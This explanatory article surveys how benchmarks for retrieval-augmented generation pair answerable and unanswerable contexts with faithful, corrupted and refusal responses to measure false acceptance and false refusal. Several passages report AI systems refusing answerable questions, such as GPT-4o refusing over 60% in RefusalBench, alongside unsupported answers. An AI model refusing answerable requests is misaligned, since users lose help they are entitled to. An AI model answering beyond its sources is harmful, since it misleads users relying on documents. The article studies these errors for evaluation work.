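# Pairing retrieval contexts with responses to test whether RAG models answer, refuse or accept unsupported content

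## What is paired with what, and what the four outcomes mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from passages fetched for it. A search component called the retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, and the system passes the best matches to the model along with the question. Organisations use RAG where facts change faster than developers retrain models, or where the facts are in documents that the model never saw in training. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example. AVA answers policy researchers' questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports, gives page references, and replies "I don't know" when the reports do not support an answer.

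Retrievers often fail, commonly by returning a passage on the right subject that lacks the fact the user wanted. A RAG model therefore has to balance answering when the passages support an answer against refusing when they don't. Some benchmarks test both by crossing two kinds of context with three kinds of response. The context is the set of passages supplied with the question, plus any earlier dialogue. It is answerable if it contains enough evidence to answer the question and unanswerable otherwise, even if the answer is easy to find elsewhere. In this literature, a refusal means saying that the context does not allow an answer, not declining a dangerous request.

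### True answers and supported answers

The labels in these benchmarks record whether a response is supported, not whether it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a made-up document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but contradicts the only source the user asked about. The paper therefore distinguishes factuality, which is judged against the world, from hallucination, which is judged against the model's input or training data.

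A statement can also be supported by the context but false. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if and only if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind (a question about a birthplace needs a place), and the definition deliberately allows the answer to be wrong. Joren and colleagues allow this because a RAG system in use has no answer key, so any check on the context has to rely on the question and the passages alone. By their definition, an out-of-date leaflet is a sufficient context, and a model that repeats its figure has responded as it should, even if the figure has since changed.

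### Two contexts, three responses

In an invented example, a bank customer asks, "What is the maximum term of the home-improvement loan?" The bank's product sheet contains the sentence "The home-improvement loan runs for at most seven years." This is the gold passage, the source of the reference answer. The bank's page on applications contains the sentence "Applicants for the home-improvement loan choose a term when they apply, and the interest rate stays fixed for the whole of that term." This passage is a hard negative because a search engine would rank the page high for mentioning the loan and using the word "term" twice, but nobody could work out the maximum from it.

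Three responses can be paired with these passages. The original response, written from the gold passage, is "The maximum term is seven years." The corrupted response, "The maximum term is nine years," changes the number so that the gold passage no longer supports it. The refusal is "The documents do not give the maximum term."

| | Original response ("seven years") | Corrupted response ("nine years") | Refusal |
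|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable context** (includes the product sheet) | Faithful answer | Unfaithful answer | False refusal |
| **Unanswerable context** (only pages like the one on applications) | False acceptance | Not used in K-FinHallu | True refusal |

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this plan to Korean financial documents. Its benchmark has 808 test samples, with ten passages in each context, and uses five of the six pairings. When the context is answerable, the original response is labeled Faithful Answer and a refusal is labeled False Refusal. When the context is unanswerable, the original response is labeled False Acceptance and a refusal is labeled True Refusal.

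An answerable context paired with a corrupted response can receive one of three labels, depending on the edit. "Nine years" would be Contradictory because it conflicts with the product sheet. "Seven years, with extensions on request" would be Unverifiable if no passage mentioned extensions. "The interest rate stays fixed for the whole term" would be Irrelevance because it doesn't answer the customer's question, though the passages may well support it. Cho and colleagues leave out the sixth pairing, a corrupted response with an unanswerable context, which would test whether a model detects an answer that is both unsupported and wrong.

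The column for the original response shows why each response is paired with more than one context. "Seven years" remains true throughout, but its label changes from faithful answer to false acceptance when the context no longer includes the product sheet. The refusal changes in the opposite direction, from incorrect to correct. The corrupted response is included because, without it, a model could label every pairing correctly by checking only whether the context can answer the question and whether the response is a refusal, without comparing the number in the answer with the number in the passage.

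Cho and colleagues use the word "hallucination" more broadly than most readers would expect. In their two-way test, they count every incorrect behaviour as a hallucination, including false refusal, in which the model invents nothing about loans. In their four-way test, they give false refusal its own class but put false acceptance in the class Hallucination, along with the three kinds of corrupted answer.

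### When a false acceptance is correct

A falsely accepted response can still be factually correct. In K-FinHallu it usually is, because Cho and colleagues make these pairings by keeping the original response and replacing the passages with hard negatives. The response is still correct if the source document was. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) separately measure the equivalent event when models write their own answers. They call it leakage and define it as the probability that a model produces the reference answer although the context is insufficient.

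Cho and colleagues say a correct answer can count as an error because financial information goes out of date, and conclusions in finance have to come from authoritative evidence instead of what a model absorbed in training. Suppose the bank cut the maximum to five years last month. A model trained earlier would still answer "seven years" just as fluently, and a customer who had only the page on applications could not tell that the answer was out of date. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that leaked answers make a model look more helpful but carry the most risk where its memorised knowledge is old or wrong.

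Another reason is that ordinary correctness scores favour models that ignore the documents, as Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*. Suppose a full reference answer consists of four claims and the documents support only two of them. A model that keeps to the documents can recover at most half the claims, while a model that draws on memorised knowledge can recover all four and score twice as high for doing what the test should discourage. In general, if A is the set of reference claims and D is the set of claims obtainable from the documents, the recall of a model that keeps to the documents cannot exceed |A ∩ D| / |A|. Song and colleagues correct for this by calculating recall only over the reference claims that the documents support.

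Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory probably does not explain all of these correct answers, since some remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no context. A passage that does not settle a question can still narrow the options enough for a good guess. "Leakage" is therefore slightly too strong a name, because the measure counts correct answers without support but does not identify their source.

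The case against the strict rule is that a customer asking about the maximum term may well prefer a correct answer without a source to no answer. Joren and colleagues' ideal model answers correctly whenever the context and its own knowledge are together enough, and abstains otherwise. By that standard, answering "seven years" when given the page on applications could be a success. Song and colleagues require support from the documents, but concede in a footnote that models are expected to use their own knowledge in many applications.

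Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 AI responses each. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. A short explanation raised it to 1.91, but only where refusals were infrequent. The experiment did not include correct answers that lacked support in a document, but people who prefer a false answer to none would presumably welcome a correct one. Satisfaction is still a poor guide to what a model ought to do, because it would also reward false answers.

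Professionals with more at stake seem to have the opposite preference. Most of the 20 AVA users whom Karnatak and colleagues interviewed preferred an explicit "I do not know" to speculation in high-stakes work, but one participant responded to repeated refusals by saying, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

So whether a response counts as a false acceptance depends on what the designer wants the system to do. A bank that has to stand behind every figure has good reason to adopt the strict rule, but the makers of a general assistant may not. A designer who adopts it has to state it to the model, or the test will penalise the model for a reasonable reading of the task. Cho and colleagues instruct the model to judge only from the dialogue and the documents, not from its internal knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues instruct models to answer only from the context.

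### Judging a response and writing one

Researchers use these contexts in two quite different tests. Write q for the question, c for the context, r for the response and M for the model under test. In a judging test the response is an input:

label = M(q, c, r)

The model receives the question, a context and a ready-made response, and returns a label, which the designer compares with the known correct one. In an answering test the response is the output:

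r ~ M( · | q, c)

Here the model receives only the question and the context, and generates its own response. A grader, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response is a refusal and, if not, whether it is correct.

K-FinHallu mainly tests whether a model can predict if a response is faithful, given the dialogue history, the question and the passages. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tests the answers a model gives itself.

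The term "false acceptance" means different things in judging tests and answering tests. In a judging test, it labels a pairing that the designer put together, and the model errs by passing that pairing as faithful. In an answering test, it is something the model does itself when it gives an answer that the context doesn't support. A model may make one of these errors without making the other. For example, it might recognise that "seven years" has no support in the page on applications when judging someone else's answer, but write "seven years" from the same page when the customer asks.

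Cho and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each wrote responses for 404 of the benchmark's samples. False refusals made up 186 of GPT-4o's 214 errors, while false acceptances made up 44 of Gemini's 68. The two models mostly made opposite kinds of error when writing answers, a difference that a score for labelling existing answers would not have measured.

### The two error rates

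An answering test yields two basic error rates, each with its own denominator:

- **False acceptance rate** = unanswerable contexts from which the model answered ÷ all unanswerable contexts
- **False refusal rate** = answerable contexts for which the model refused ÷ all answerable contexts

A single accuracy figure hides both. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses a benchmark of 736 questions, of which 608 are answerable. A model that answers every one of them makes the right decision 608 times, for an accuracy of 0.826, although its false acceptance rate is 100%. The arithmetic behind this is

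accuracy = 1 − (0.826 × false refusal rate + 0.174 × false acceptance rate)

where accuracy refers only to the decision to answer or refuse. On this mix of questions, one percentage point of false refusals costs nearly five times as much accuracy as one point of false acceptances. The ratio comes from the proportions of the test set and says nothing about which error does more harm.

Either rate alone is also misleading, since a model that refuses everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. On the single-document test in *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

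Subtracting the false refusal rate from 100% does not give the share of faithful answers, because a model that reads the product sheet and writes "nine years" makes neither a false refusal nor a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate includes both correct and incorrect answers. If the model answers from the page on applications, "seven years" and "nine years" both count as false acceptances, but only "seven years" would count as leakage.

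The names vary from paper to paper. Muhamed and colleagues call the false acceptance rate the missed refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues call the two errors over-answering and over-abstention, and Song and colleagues call them over-responsiveness and excessive refusal. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, uses the terms false refusal rate and false acceptance rate for tests that supply no context, so its figures are not comparable with rates from a RAG test. Its false refusal rate is the share of questions a model declines although the answer was presumably in its training data, and its false acceptance rate concerns questions about things that do not exist.

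### Why the contexts are fixed in advance

All of these labels depend on knowing what the context contains, and a live retriever makes that uncertain. If the search misses the product sheet, the model is right to refuse, but scoring it against the expected answer, "seven years", would record a false refusal and count the retriever's failure as the model's error. Cho and colleagues give this as their reason for supplying a controlled set of passages, which they checked by hand. Song and colleagues also want to measure the model without a weak retriever lowering its score.

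Passages supplied with a dataset can be insufficient, just as live search results can. Joren and colleagues examined MuSiQue, a standard question-answering dataset that includes its passages, and their automatic rater found the context insufficient in 55.4% of cases. Somebody therefore has to verify what the passages contain, even when they are fixed. The designer can then hold the question and the response constant, swap the passages, and attribute any change in the model's behaviour to the swap.

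The two rates describe only how a model responds to a given kind of context, but customers use the whole system. AVA shows how much the rest of the system matters. An early version with about 50 reports refused 40–70% of queries. Karnatak and colleagues then enlarged the library to more than 4,000 reports without changing the threshold for sufficient evidence, and refusals fell to roughly 10%. Predicting how often a deployed system will give unsupported answers requires both the model's false acceptance rate and the share of real questions for which the retriever fails to return the evidence. Tests with fixed contexts cannot measure that share.

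## Building contexts that contain the answer and contexts that do not

A designer can prove that a context is answerable by pointing to the passage with the answer. Proving that a context is unanswerable is much harder, because the designer has to rule out every passage, every combination of passages and, in a conversation, everything the assistant said earlier.

### Certifying an answerable context

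Most designers start from a reading-comprehension dataset, in which annotators have already linked each question to a passage. K-FinHallu uses a public collection of Korean financial documents, where each question comes with a reference answer and a "clue text", the span of the passage from which a reader derives the answer. In the bank example, the clue text would be "runs for at most seven years". Cho and colleagues rank the passages by their similarity to the question and fill the context with ten of them, making sure to include the gold passage. A search engine cannot use a customer's conversational question like "And how long can I take?", so the search runs on a rewritten question that makes sense on its own.

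People agree quite readily on whether a document answers a question. When four annotators rated a sample of K-FinHallu dialogues, their agreement was 0.95 on answerability and 0.75 on whether the conversation was coherent. A language model judge agreed with the annotators on answerability at a rate of 0.91.

Many datasets have no marked span, and some have wrong reference answers. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context still works for these datasets, because it requires only that the context support some plausible answer. Entailment, the older test, checks whether the context establishes a known answer. A context that entails the reference answer is always sufficient, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, an old leaflet that gives a nine-year maximum is sufficient for the customer's question, although it does not entail the reference answer, "seven years".

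Joren and colleagues add rules for harder cases. A reader may combine several facts from the context but may not assume a missing one, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born. If the question is ambiguous, the context must both resolve the ambiguity and answer the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to name Ali's country, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes enough if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The reader still has to know that Marseille is in France, so the definition cannot completely exclude outside knowledge. Careful annotators could disagree about how much such knowledge to allow.

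Sufficiency is also a stricter standard than relevance, which search engines optimise for. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the same work, says that "the context's relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure". For example, the bank's page on applications is highly relevant to the customer's question but doesn't answer it.

To label contexts in bulk, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, then compared its labels with human ones on 115 deliberately difficult items. Gemini was right on 93.0% of them, while checking whether the reference answer appears in the text was right on 80.9%. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that 62 of the 115 contexts were sufficient. They also imply that Gemini labelled 53 contexts insufficient, 4 of them wrongly, and that the text search would have labelled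 61 insufficient, 15 of them wrongly. A designer who collects unanswerable contexts by picking those without the answer string could therefore be wrong about a quarter of them, at least on material this difficult.

For RefusalBench's single-document test, Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions whose passage contained an official short answer and which all their frontier models answered correctly before any editing. They then drew 100 of these at random. If a model later fails on an edited version, the original question was probably not too hard for it. The correct answers don't prove that the passage was sufficient, since a model may have answered from memory.

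### Filling the context with hard negatives

Designers have four main ways to make an unanswerable context. Applied to the home-improvement loan, they look like this:

| Method | What the designer changes | What the model might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | Replaces every passage that supports the answer | The same question, with the page on applications and others like it |
| Removal or blurring | Rewrites the key sentence | "The home-improvement loan runs for a limited period." |
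| Controlled defect | Adds a flaw of a chosen kind and severity | The product sheet and a second, equally current sheet with a ten-year maximum |
| New question | Leaves the documents as they are | "What is the maximum term of the boat loan?", with no document that covers boat loans |

K-FinHallu uses hard negatives. The difficulty is that a search for similar passages also finds passages that give the answer in other words, such as an advice page that tells customers they can "spread repayments over up to 84 months". Cho and colleagues call these positive passages. To keep them out, they run a language model down the ranking, starting with the most similar passage, and have it make two yes-or-no judgments about each one:

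1. **Sufficiency:** whether this passage alone, without outside knowledge, is enough to answer the question.
2. **Clue presence:** whether the passage states the clue text or logically supports it.

A passage counts as a hard negative only if the model outputs "no" both times. The process continues until there are enough hard negatives, and human annotators then check all of them for positive passages the model missed.

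The two checks catch different problems. An old product sheet with a ten-year maximum does not contain the clue text, so it would pass the second check. The first check should reject it, because a reader could still answer the question from it, though wrongly. The second check is useful when the model overlooks the answer at the first attempt, because it gives the model the exact evidence to look for.

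Both checks examine one passage at a time, so they can miss an answer that is split across passages. Suppose one page of the bank's website classifies the home-improvement loan as a "Type B" loan, and another page limits Type B loans to seven years. Neither page alone answers the question or supports the clue text, so both would pass as hard negatives, even though together they give the answer. An annotator looking for individual positive passages could also miss the combination.

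A little evidence on how much this matters comes from Joren and colleagues, who also tried FLAMe, a rating model that can read only short texts. They split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and called the context sufficient if any single chunk was. FLAMe found 93.5% of the sufficient contexts, the same share as Gemini, so judging the chunks separately did not seem to make it miss many answers. But a chunk of that length can hold several passages, and the risk of missing an answer is presumably greater for questions that need several facts.

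Earlier dialogue can also contain the answer. From the fourth turn of a conversation onward, Cho and colleagues occasionally insert questions that ask the assistant to confirm something it said before. Suppose the assistant gave the seven-year maximum in the second turn, and in the fifth the customer asks, "So seven years is the longest I can take?" If the designer replaces the passages with hard negatives, the answer is still in the conversation. The paper's general definition of answerability covers the dialogue as well as the passages, so this context would be answerable. But its definition of false acceptance mentions only evidence missing from the passages, so "Yes, seven years" would be an error. The two-stage filter checks only the passages, so it would not detect the conflict.

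Either definition is defensible. A bank may not want its assistant to treat its own earlier statements as evidence, particularly as the system replaces the passages at every turn and the original source is no longer present. But the designer has to choose one and put it in the instructions. If earlier dialogue counts, the simplest safeguard would be to run it through the filter as an eleventh passage. K-FinHallu's test set contains only 39 false-acceptance samples, so each mislabelled one changes the score for that class by more than two and a half percentage points.

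Of the four methods, hard negatives most closely resemble the results of a real search that fails. The passages are unedited, so there are no awkward joins for a model to detect. However, the filter skips passages that contain the answer and continues down the ranking, so an unanswerable context probably includes passages slightly less similar to the question. A model might learn to refuse when the match looks weak, without checking whether the passages contain the answer.

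### Removing or blurring the key fact

Zhang and colleagues wanted two contexts that differ in the key information and almost nothing else. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, takes 1,000 questions from SQuAD, which has one Wikipedia passage per question, and another 1,000 from ConFiQA, which has both a true and a counterfactual context per question. The counterfactual context contradicts known facts, but Zhang and colleagues also treat it as sufficient because a model that follows it can answer the question.

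The language model Qwen3-32B then rewrites each context. It is instructed to go through the passage sentence by sentence, remove any sentence that mentions the old answer, and leave the others unchanged. It may replace a removed sentence only if the text would otherwise be incoherent. It must also explain why the answer is now unknown.

Two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and kept only those that lacked sufficient evidence: 762 of the 1,000 single-passage items and 791 of the 1,000 ConFiQA items. Zhang and colleagues take these rates as a sign that the procedure works, though between a fifth and a quarter of the rewrites failed the check. They built training data in the same way but without the human check, including 1,997 single-passage examples. If the rewriting failed equally often there, about 475 of those examples would train a model to refuse when the evidence is still present.

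The wording of the prompt suggests one reason for the failures. It targets sentences that mention the answer, but other sentences can still imply it. Even after "at most seven years" is deleted, a model can infer the limit if the product sheet also contains "A customer who borrows in March 2026 must finish repaying by March 2033". Blurring has a similar problem, since "less than a decade" still rules out a nonsensical answer and encourages the model to guess.

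For questions that need several passages, Zhang and colleagues simply replace one of the supporting passages, which are marked in the source datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with an irrelevant one. PFaithBench includes all 1,000 of these items. Replacing a passage avoids the errors of rewriting, but it does not guarantee that the question becomes unanswerable. Suppose a customer asks, "Do the home-improvement loan and the car loan both run for up to ten years?" If the sheet for the home-improvement loan gives a different maximum, the model can answer "no" without the sheet for the car loan.

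Questions that appear to need several passages often don't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, examined MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of questions meant to require facts from two to four pieces of text. They attributed up to 96.7% of models' answering performance on this benchmark to reasoning that never connects the pieces. Zhang and colleagues used two other datasets, so the figure does not carry over, but it is a good reason to recheck whether a question can still be answered after a passage is removed.

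Removing a fact from a passage gives the designer more control than replacing ten passages. If the model answers from the original and refuses after the edit, the missing fact is very likely the reason. The test is also demanding, because the edited passage still has the right subject, the right names and most of the right details.

The disadvantage is that only the unanswerable version contains a sentence written by a language model or a gap left by a deleted sentence, so a model could learn to recognise the editing. A designer could reduce this risk by having the same language model rewrite an unimportant sentence in the answerable version. The irrelevant passages in the multi-passage items may be even easier to notice because they are unrelated to the passages around them, and a hard negative would be a better replacement.

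### Introducing a controlled defect

Missing information is only one reason why a context may fail to support an answer. Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench to cover six, which look like this in the bank example:

- **Ambiguity:** the sheet gives the maximum for "the improvement loan", and the bank has two loans that fit the name.
- **Contradiction:** one current sheet gives seven years and another gives ten.
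- **Missing information:** no passage gives a maximum.
- **False premise:** the customer asks about a loan that, according to the documents, the bank does not offer.
- **Granularity mismatch:** the customer asks for the average term across all borrowers, and the passages describe only two of them.
- **Epistemic mismatch:** the customer asks which of two loans is more pleasant to have, and the passages contain only facts about them.

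Each category has three levels of intensity. A low-intensity edit introduces a complication that a competent model should resolve, so the correct response is still an answer. In the bank example, a low-intensity contradiction might be a ten-year sheet marked "replaced by the current sheet". At medium intensity the information is clearly inadequate, and at high intensity the flaw is severe, often a logical paradox. The benchmark has 176 editing instructions, about ten for each combination of category and level.

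The low level corrects a weakness of the previous method. A model that refuses whenever a text looks edited or odd would do well on the medium and high levels, but it would also refuse at the low level, where refusing is wrong. These items therefore separate models that only notice a complication from those that can tell whether it matters.

RefusalBench is less suitable for isolating the effect of a change in context. Some of its edits alter the question instead of the passages, as the last three examples above do. It also requires the model to give the right reason for refusing, which is a separate skill from recognising that it should refuse.

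Muhamed and colleagues had Claude-4-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Nova-Pro write the edits. The same four models then checked every edit against seven criteria, including whether it followed the instruction and reached the intended intensity. The researchers kept only the edits that all four models approved. They drew 1,600 items from this pool for the single-document test and 1,506 for a second test with ten passages per context.

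The verification results show why one model's approval is not enough. On the single-document test, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of those by other models, but the rates varied widely by model. Claude-4-Sonnet approved only 75.7% of its own edits, while the other models approved 97.3% of them. On the ten-passage test, Nova-Pro approved 98.5% of its own edits, while the others approved only 55.5% of them.

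Muhamed and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of verifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.19 on the single-document test and fell as low as 0.061. They conclude that the models apply fundamentally different standards of quality.

Kappa makes the disagreement look worse than it is, though. If two verifiers each approve 90% of edits at random, they will agree 82% of the time and still have a kappa of 0. Cho and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead for their own annotators to avoid this effect. The low kappa values do show that the verifiers rarely objected to the same edits. This supports requiring unanimity, since each verifier may catch faults that the others miss. However, Nova-Pro approved practically everything on the ten-passage test, so the other three verifiers effectively made the decision.

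An expert in computational linguistics then examined 180 edits from each benchmark that all four models had approved, and passed 93.1% of the single-document edits and 88.3% of the ten-passage edits. The failures are not all labelling errors, because the expert also had to fail edits that were incoherent or did not follow their instructions. With one expert and 180 items per benchmark, the rates could easily be several points off. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity does not protect against blind spots that all the verifiers share.

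Removing a fact from ten passages was also harder than removing it from one. For missing information, verifiers approved 92.8% of the edits on the single-document test and 72.5% on the ten-passage test. For false premises, which need only one clear conflict between question and context, approval rose slightly, from 94.3% to 97.1%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder with many passages because the writer has to keep every other passage from supplying the missing fact. K-FinHallu's filter deals with the same problem.

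### Writing a question the documents cannot answer

The remaining method, used in SQuAD 2.0 (2018), is the oldest of the four. Annotators wrote questions for passages that did not contain the answer, and a model had to answer or abstain. Muhamed and colleagues credit SQuAD 2.0 with making this kind of test popular. The annotators wrote the questions to be misleading, but the dataset did not control the type or severity of their flaws.

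*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, which automates the method for any collection of documents. The paper defines six categories of request that a system should not simply answer: underspecified, false-presupposition, nonsensical, modality-limited (for example, asking a text-only system for a photo), safety-concerned and out-of-database. For the first five, a language model receives a randomly chosen document and the category's definition, writes a request and explains why it fits the category. A second prompt checks the result.

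Only the out-of-database category closely matches an unanswerable context as defined here. A text-only system should decline to send a photo whatever its documents contain, and an unsafe request calls for a different kind of refusal. To create out-of-database questions, Peng and colleagues extract key phrases from the collection and use them to find recent news articles on the same subjects. A model writes a question and answer from each article. The researchers then search the original collection with each question and have a model check that none of the retrieved chunks contains the answer.

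Three of the authors reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and found that 92% fitted their category in both. However, a request that fits its category isn't necessarily unanswerable. The check on out-of-database questions covers only what the search returns, so if the search misses a passage with the answer, the question will be wrongly treated as unanswerable. A better search engine could later find that passage, and a model that used it correctly would appear to be wrong.

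Liu and colleagues used the UAEval4RAG method to write questions for two other document collections and gave them to systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The systems answered between 26% and 39% of the questions correctly, although the articles with the answers were not in the collections. Liu and colleagues attribute this to memorised knowledge, in which case the labels would still be correct. But the systems could also have found answers in passages that the check missed, and the labels for those questions would then be wrong. The systems correctly answered only 12% to 19% of Liu and colleagues' own questions, which draw on articles published after the models' training and have to pass further checks.

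This method lets an organisation test its actual documents without editing or removing anything. Its drawback is that answerable and unanswerable items contain different questions. A model may refuse because a question sounds unusual or mentions a very recent event, and the designer cannot rule that out by comparing the model's responses to the same question in two contexts. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on answerable and unanswerable examples from different datasets, the models appeared to learn which dataset an example came from.

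### How a wrong context label distorts the results

If the hard negatives include a passage that supports the original response, both labels for that context are wrong. The response is labelled a false acceptance although it is faithful, and the refusal is labelled correct although it is a false refusal, so the test penalises a model for using the supporting passage to answer.

The size of the effect depends on how good the model is. Let e be the share of supposedly unanswerable contexts that do contain the answer, a the model's real false acceptance rate and r its real false refusal rate. If the model treats the mislabelled contexts like any other answerable ones, then

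measured false acceptance rate = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − r)

If e is 7.5%, roughly the share implied by Gemini's labels on the 115 difficult items, a model with real error rates of 5% would have a measured false acceptance rate of nearly 12%. A perfect model would have a measured rate of 7.5%. For a model that answers from half of all unanswerable contexts, the measured rate would rise only from 50% to about 53%. The same labels can therefore be accurate enough to compare weak models but too noisy to compare strong ones.

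Labelling insufficient contexts as answerable inflates the false refusal rate. Joren and colleagues found that more than half of their MuSiQue contexts were insufficient, although all of them came from the subset that the dataset's makers classify as answerable. If a designer treated those contexts as answerable without checking, a model that refused at the right times would seem to refuse falsely more than half the time. Length limits can cause the same error on a smaller scale. In the datasets that Joren and colleagues studied, somewhat fewer contexts were sufficient when cut to 2,000 tokens than at 6,000, so a designer should check the text that the model will receive.

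An easy way to look for these errors is to reread the contexts labeled unanswerable for which several models still give the reference answer. Some of the models will have remembered or guessed the answer, but Joren and colleagues also found cases in which the rater had mislabeled the context.

### Contexts with partial or conflicting evidence

Real searches often return part of an answer. If the customer asks for the maximum term and the early repayment fee, but the documents give only the term, the most helpful response is to state the term and say that the fee is missing. In a test with two labels, neither fits this response well. Joren and colleagues count incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory contexts as insufficient, so a strict grader would expect a refusal and might record the helpful response as a false acceptance.

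Designers can exclude contexts that contain only part of the answer, label them separately, or grade them by how much evidence they contain. PFaithBench in effect excludes them, because the reviewers kept a rewrite only if it clearly lacked sufficient evidence. This makes the labels more reliable and the two error rates easy to interpret. But the results then describe only clear cases, and a model that handles those well may still do badly with partial answers.

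Liu and colleagues label fully and partially unanswerable questions separately. They write each question from a group of two to six chunks of text, which can come from the collection or from outside articles. If all the chunks come from outside, the question is fully unanswerable. If at least one comes from the collection, the question is partially unanswerable, meaning that the collection has relevant information but lacks at least one fact needed for a complete and correct answer. This distinction lets a researcher see whether a model is more likely to answer when it has some of the evidence. To make full use of it, the researcher also needs a grader that can give credit for answering the supported part. Song and colleagues do this by calculating recall only over the claims that the documents support.

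Conflicts need finer labels than "contradictory", because some can be resolved and others can't. If one of the bank's two sheets has a later date and replaces the other, the model should use it. If both are current, the model should report the disagreement or refuse. RefusalBench makes this distinction through its intensity levels. In K-FinHallu, the sufficiency check should remove an outdated sheet from the unanswerable contexts, but it is meant to select hard negatives and does not protect the answerable contexts. An old sheet could still appear there beside the gold passage and make "seven years" less certain than its label suggests.

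The clearest example of grading contexts by amount of evidence comes from medicine. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) presents 1,050 diagnostic cases, each with ten possible diagnoses and a sequence of about 26 findings. Three language models independently mark the earliest point at which the findings single out the correct diagnosis, and the researchers keep a case only if all three choose the same point. That point comes after about 21 findings on average. Each case therefore provides a series of contexts for one question, most of them insufficient, with a known point at which the correct behaviour changes.

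A RAG benchmark could do the same by adding passages one at a time and recording when a model starts to answer, which a single pair of contexts can't show. However, requiring exact agreement discards the cases where the boundary is debatable. The boundary also depends on the order of the evidence. If the product sheet comes first, that passage alone is enough.

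## Preparing the original, corrupted and refusal responses

Faulty responses can lead to wrong labels even when the contexts are right. An original response with an unnoticed mistake would count as faithful, and an edit that didn't change the meaning would count as a contradiction.

### Writing and checking the original response

The reference answers in a reading-comprehension dataset respond to standalone questions, but K-FinHallu needs replies that fit a conversation, so Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the customer and the assistant. For each reply, they gave the assistant model the gold passage and the clue text so that it did not have to search ten passages for the evidence. Replies in the test set average about 16 words, which makes stray claims less likely.

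A language model judge then rated each dialogue on five criteria, including correctness, which requires a reply to agree fully with the document and answer the question. The researchers dropped every dialogue that fell below the threshold on any criterion, and kept 74.3% of those made for the test set. Dialogues could also fail for being repetitive or incoherent, so the share rejected is not an error rate. Annotators read all the remaining dialogues and revised them where necessary. On correctness, annotators agreed with one another at a rate of 0.96 and with the model judge at 0.97.

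This checking is worth the effort because the designer can use the same reply as the faithful answer, the false acceptance and the starting point for a corrupted response, so one mistake can spoil several test items.

### Three kinds of corrupted response

To corrupt a dialogue, Cho and colleagues first have a model choose a suitable turn. Contradictions, for example, go into turns with many figures or financial terms. A model then edits the reply in one of the following ways, shown here for the loan question.

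| Corruption | What the editor does | Edited response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Changes a number | "The maximum term is nine years." |
| Contradictory | Changes a qualifier | "The minimum term is seven years." |
| Contradictory | Swaps a financial term | "The maximum term of this secured loan is seven years." (The sheet describes the loan as unsecured.) |
| Contradictory | Creates a clash with earlier dialogue | "Yes, nine years, as I said before." (The assistant had said seven.) |
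| Unverifiable | Adds an invented detail | "The maximum term is seven years with branch approval." |
| Unverifiable | Adds an opinion | "The maximum term is a generous seven years." |
| Irrelevant | Moves to another aspect of the subject | "You choose the term when you apply." |
| Irrelevant | Misreads the question | "The minimum term is one year." |
| Irrelevant | Ignores a condition in the question | "Employees can borrow for seven years." (The customer asked about pensioners.) |

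The context proves a contradictory response wrong, and the proof is usually in the passages. But K-FinHallu replaces the passages at every turn, so "nine years" may contradict only the assistant's earlier statement. A model that compares the reply with the passages alone would then miss the contradiction.

The unverifiable label is hard to guarantee. Cho and colleagues give the editing model one related document and define an invented detail as one that the gold passage does not support, but the model under test receives ten passages. If another of those passages mentioned branch approval, the "invented" condition would be supported and the response would be faithful, so a reviewer has to read all ten to rule this out.

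An irrelevant response can be true and fully supported, so a checker that only tests whether the passages support each claim will approve it. But Cho and colleagues do not require the new statement to be supported. One edit they suggest is writing "1 year" when the question is about three months, which could make the response both irrelevant and wrong. Each response has only one label, so a model that identifies the other error may lose credit when it has to name the error type.

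### Keeping the edits small

Cho and colleagues instruct the editing model to change only one or two key words to create a contradiction, and to insert fewer than five words to create an unverifiable response. Both edits must preserve the structure of the original response. The model must not add unverifiable information to a contradiction, because the response would then fit two labels.

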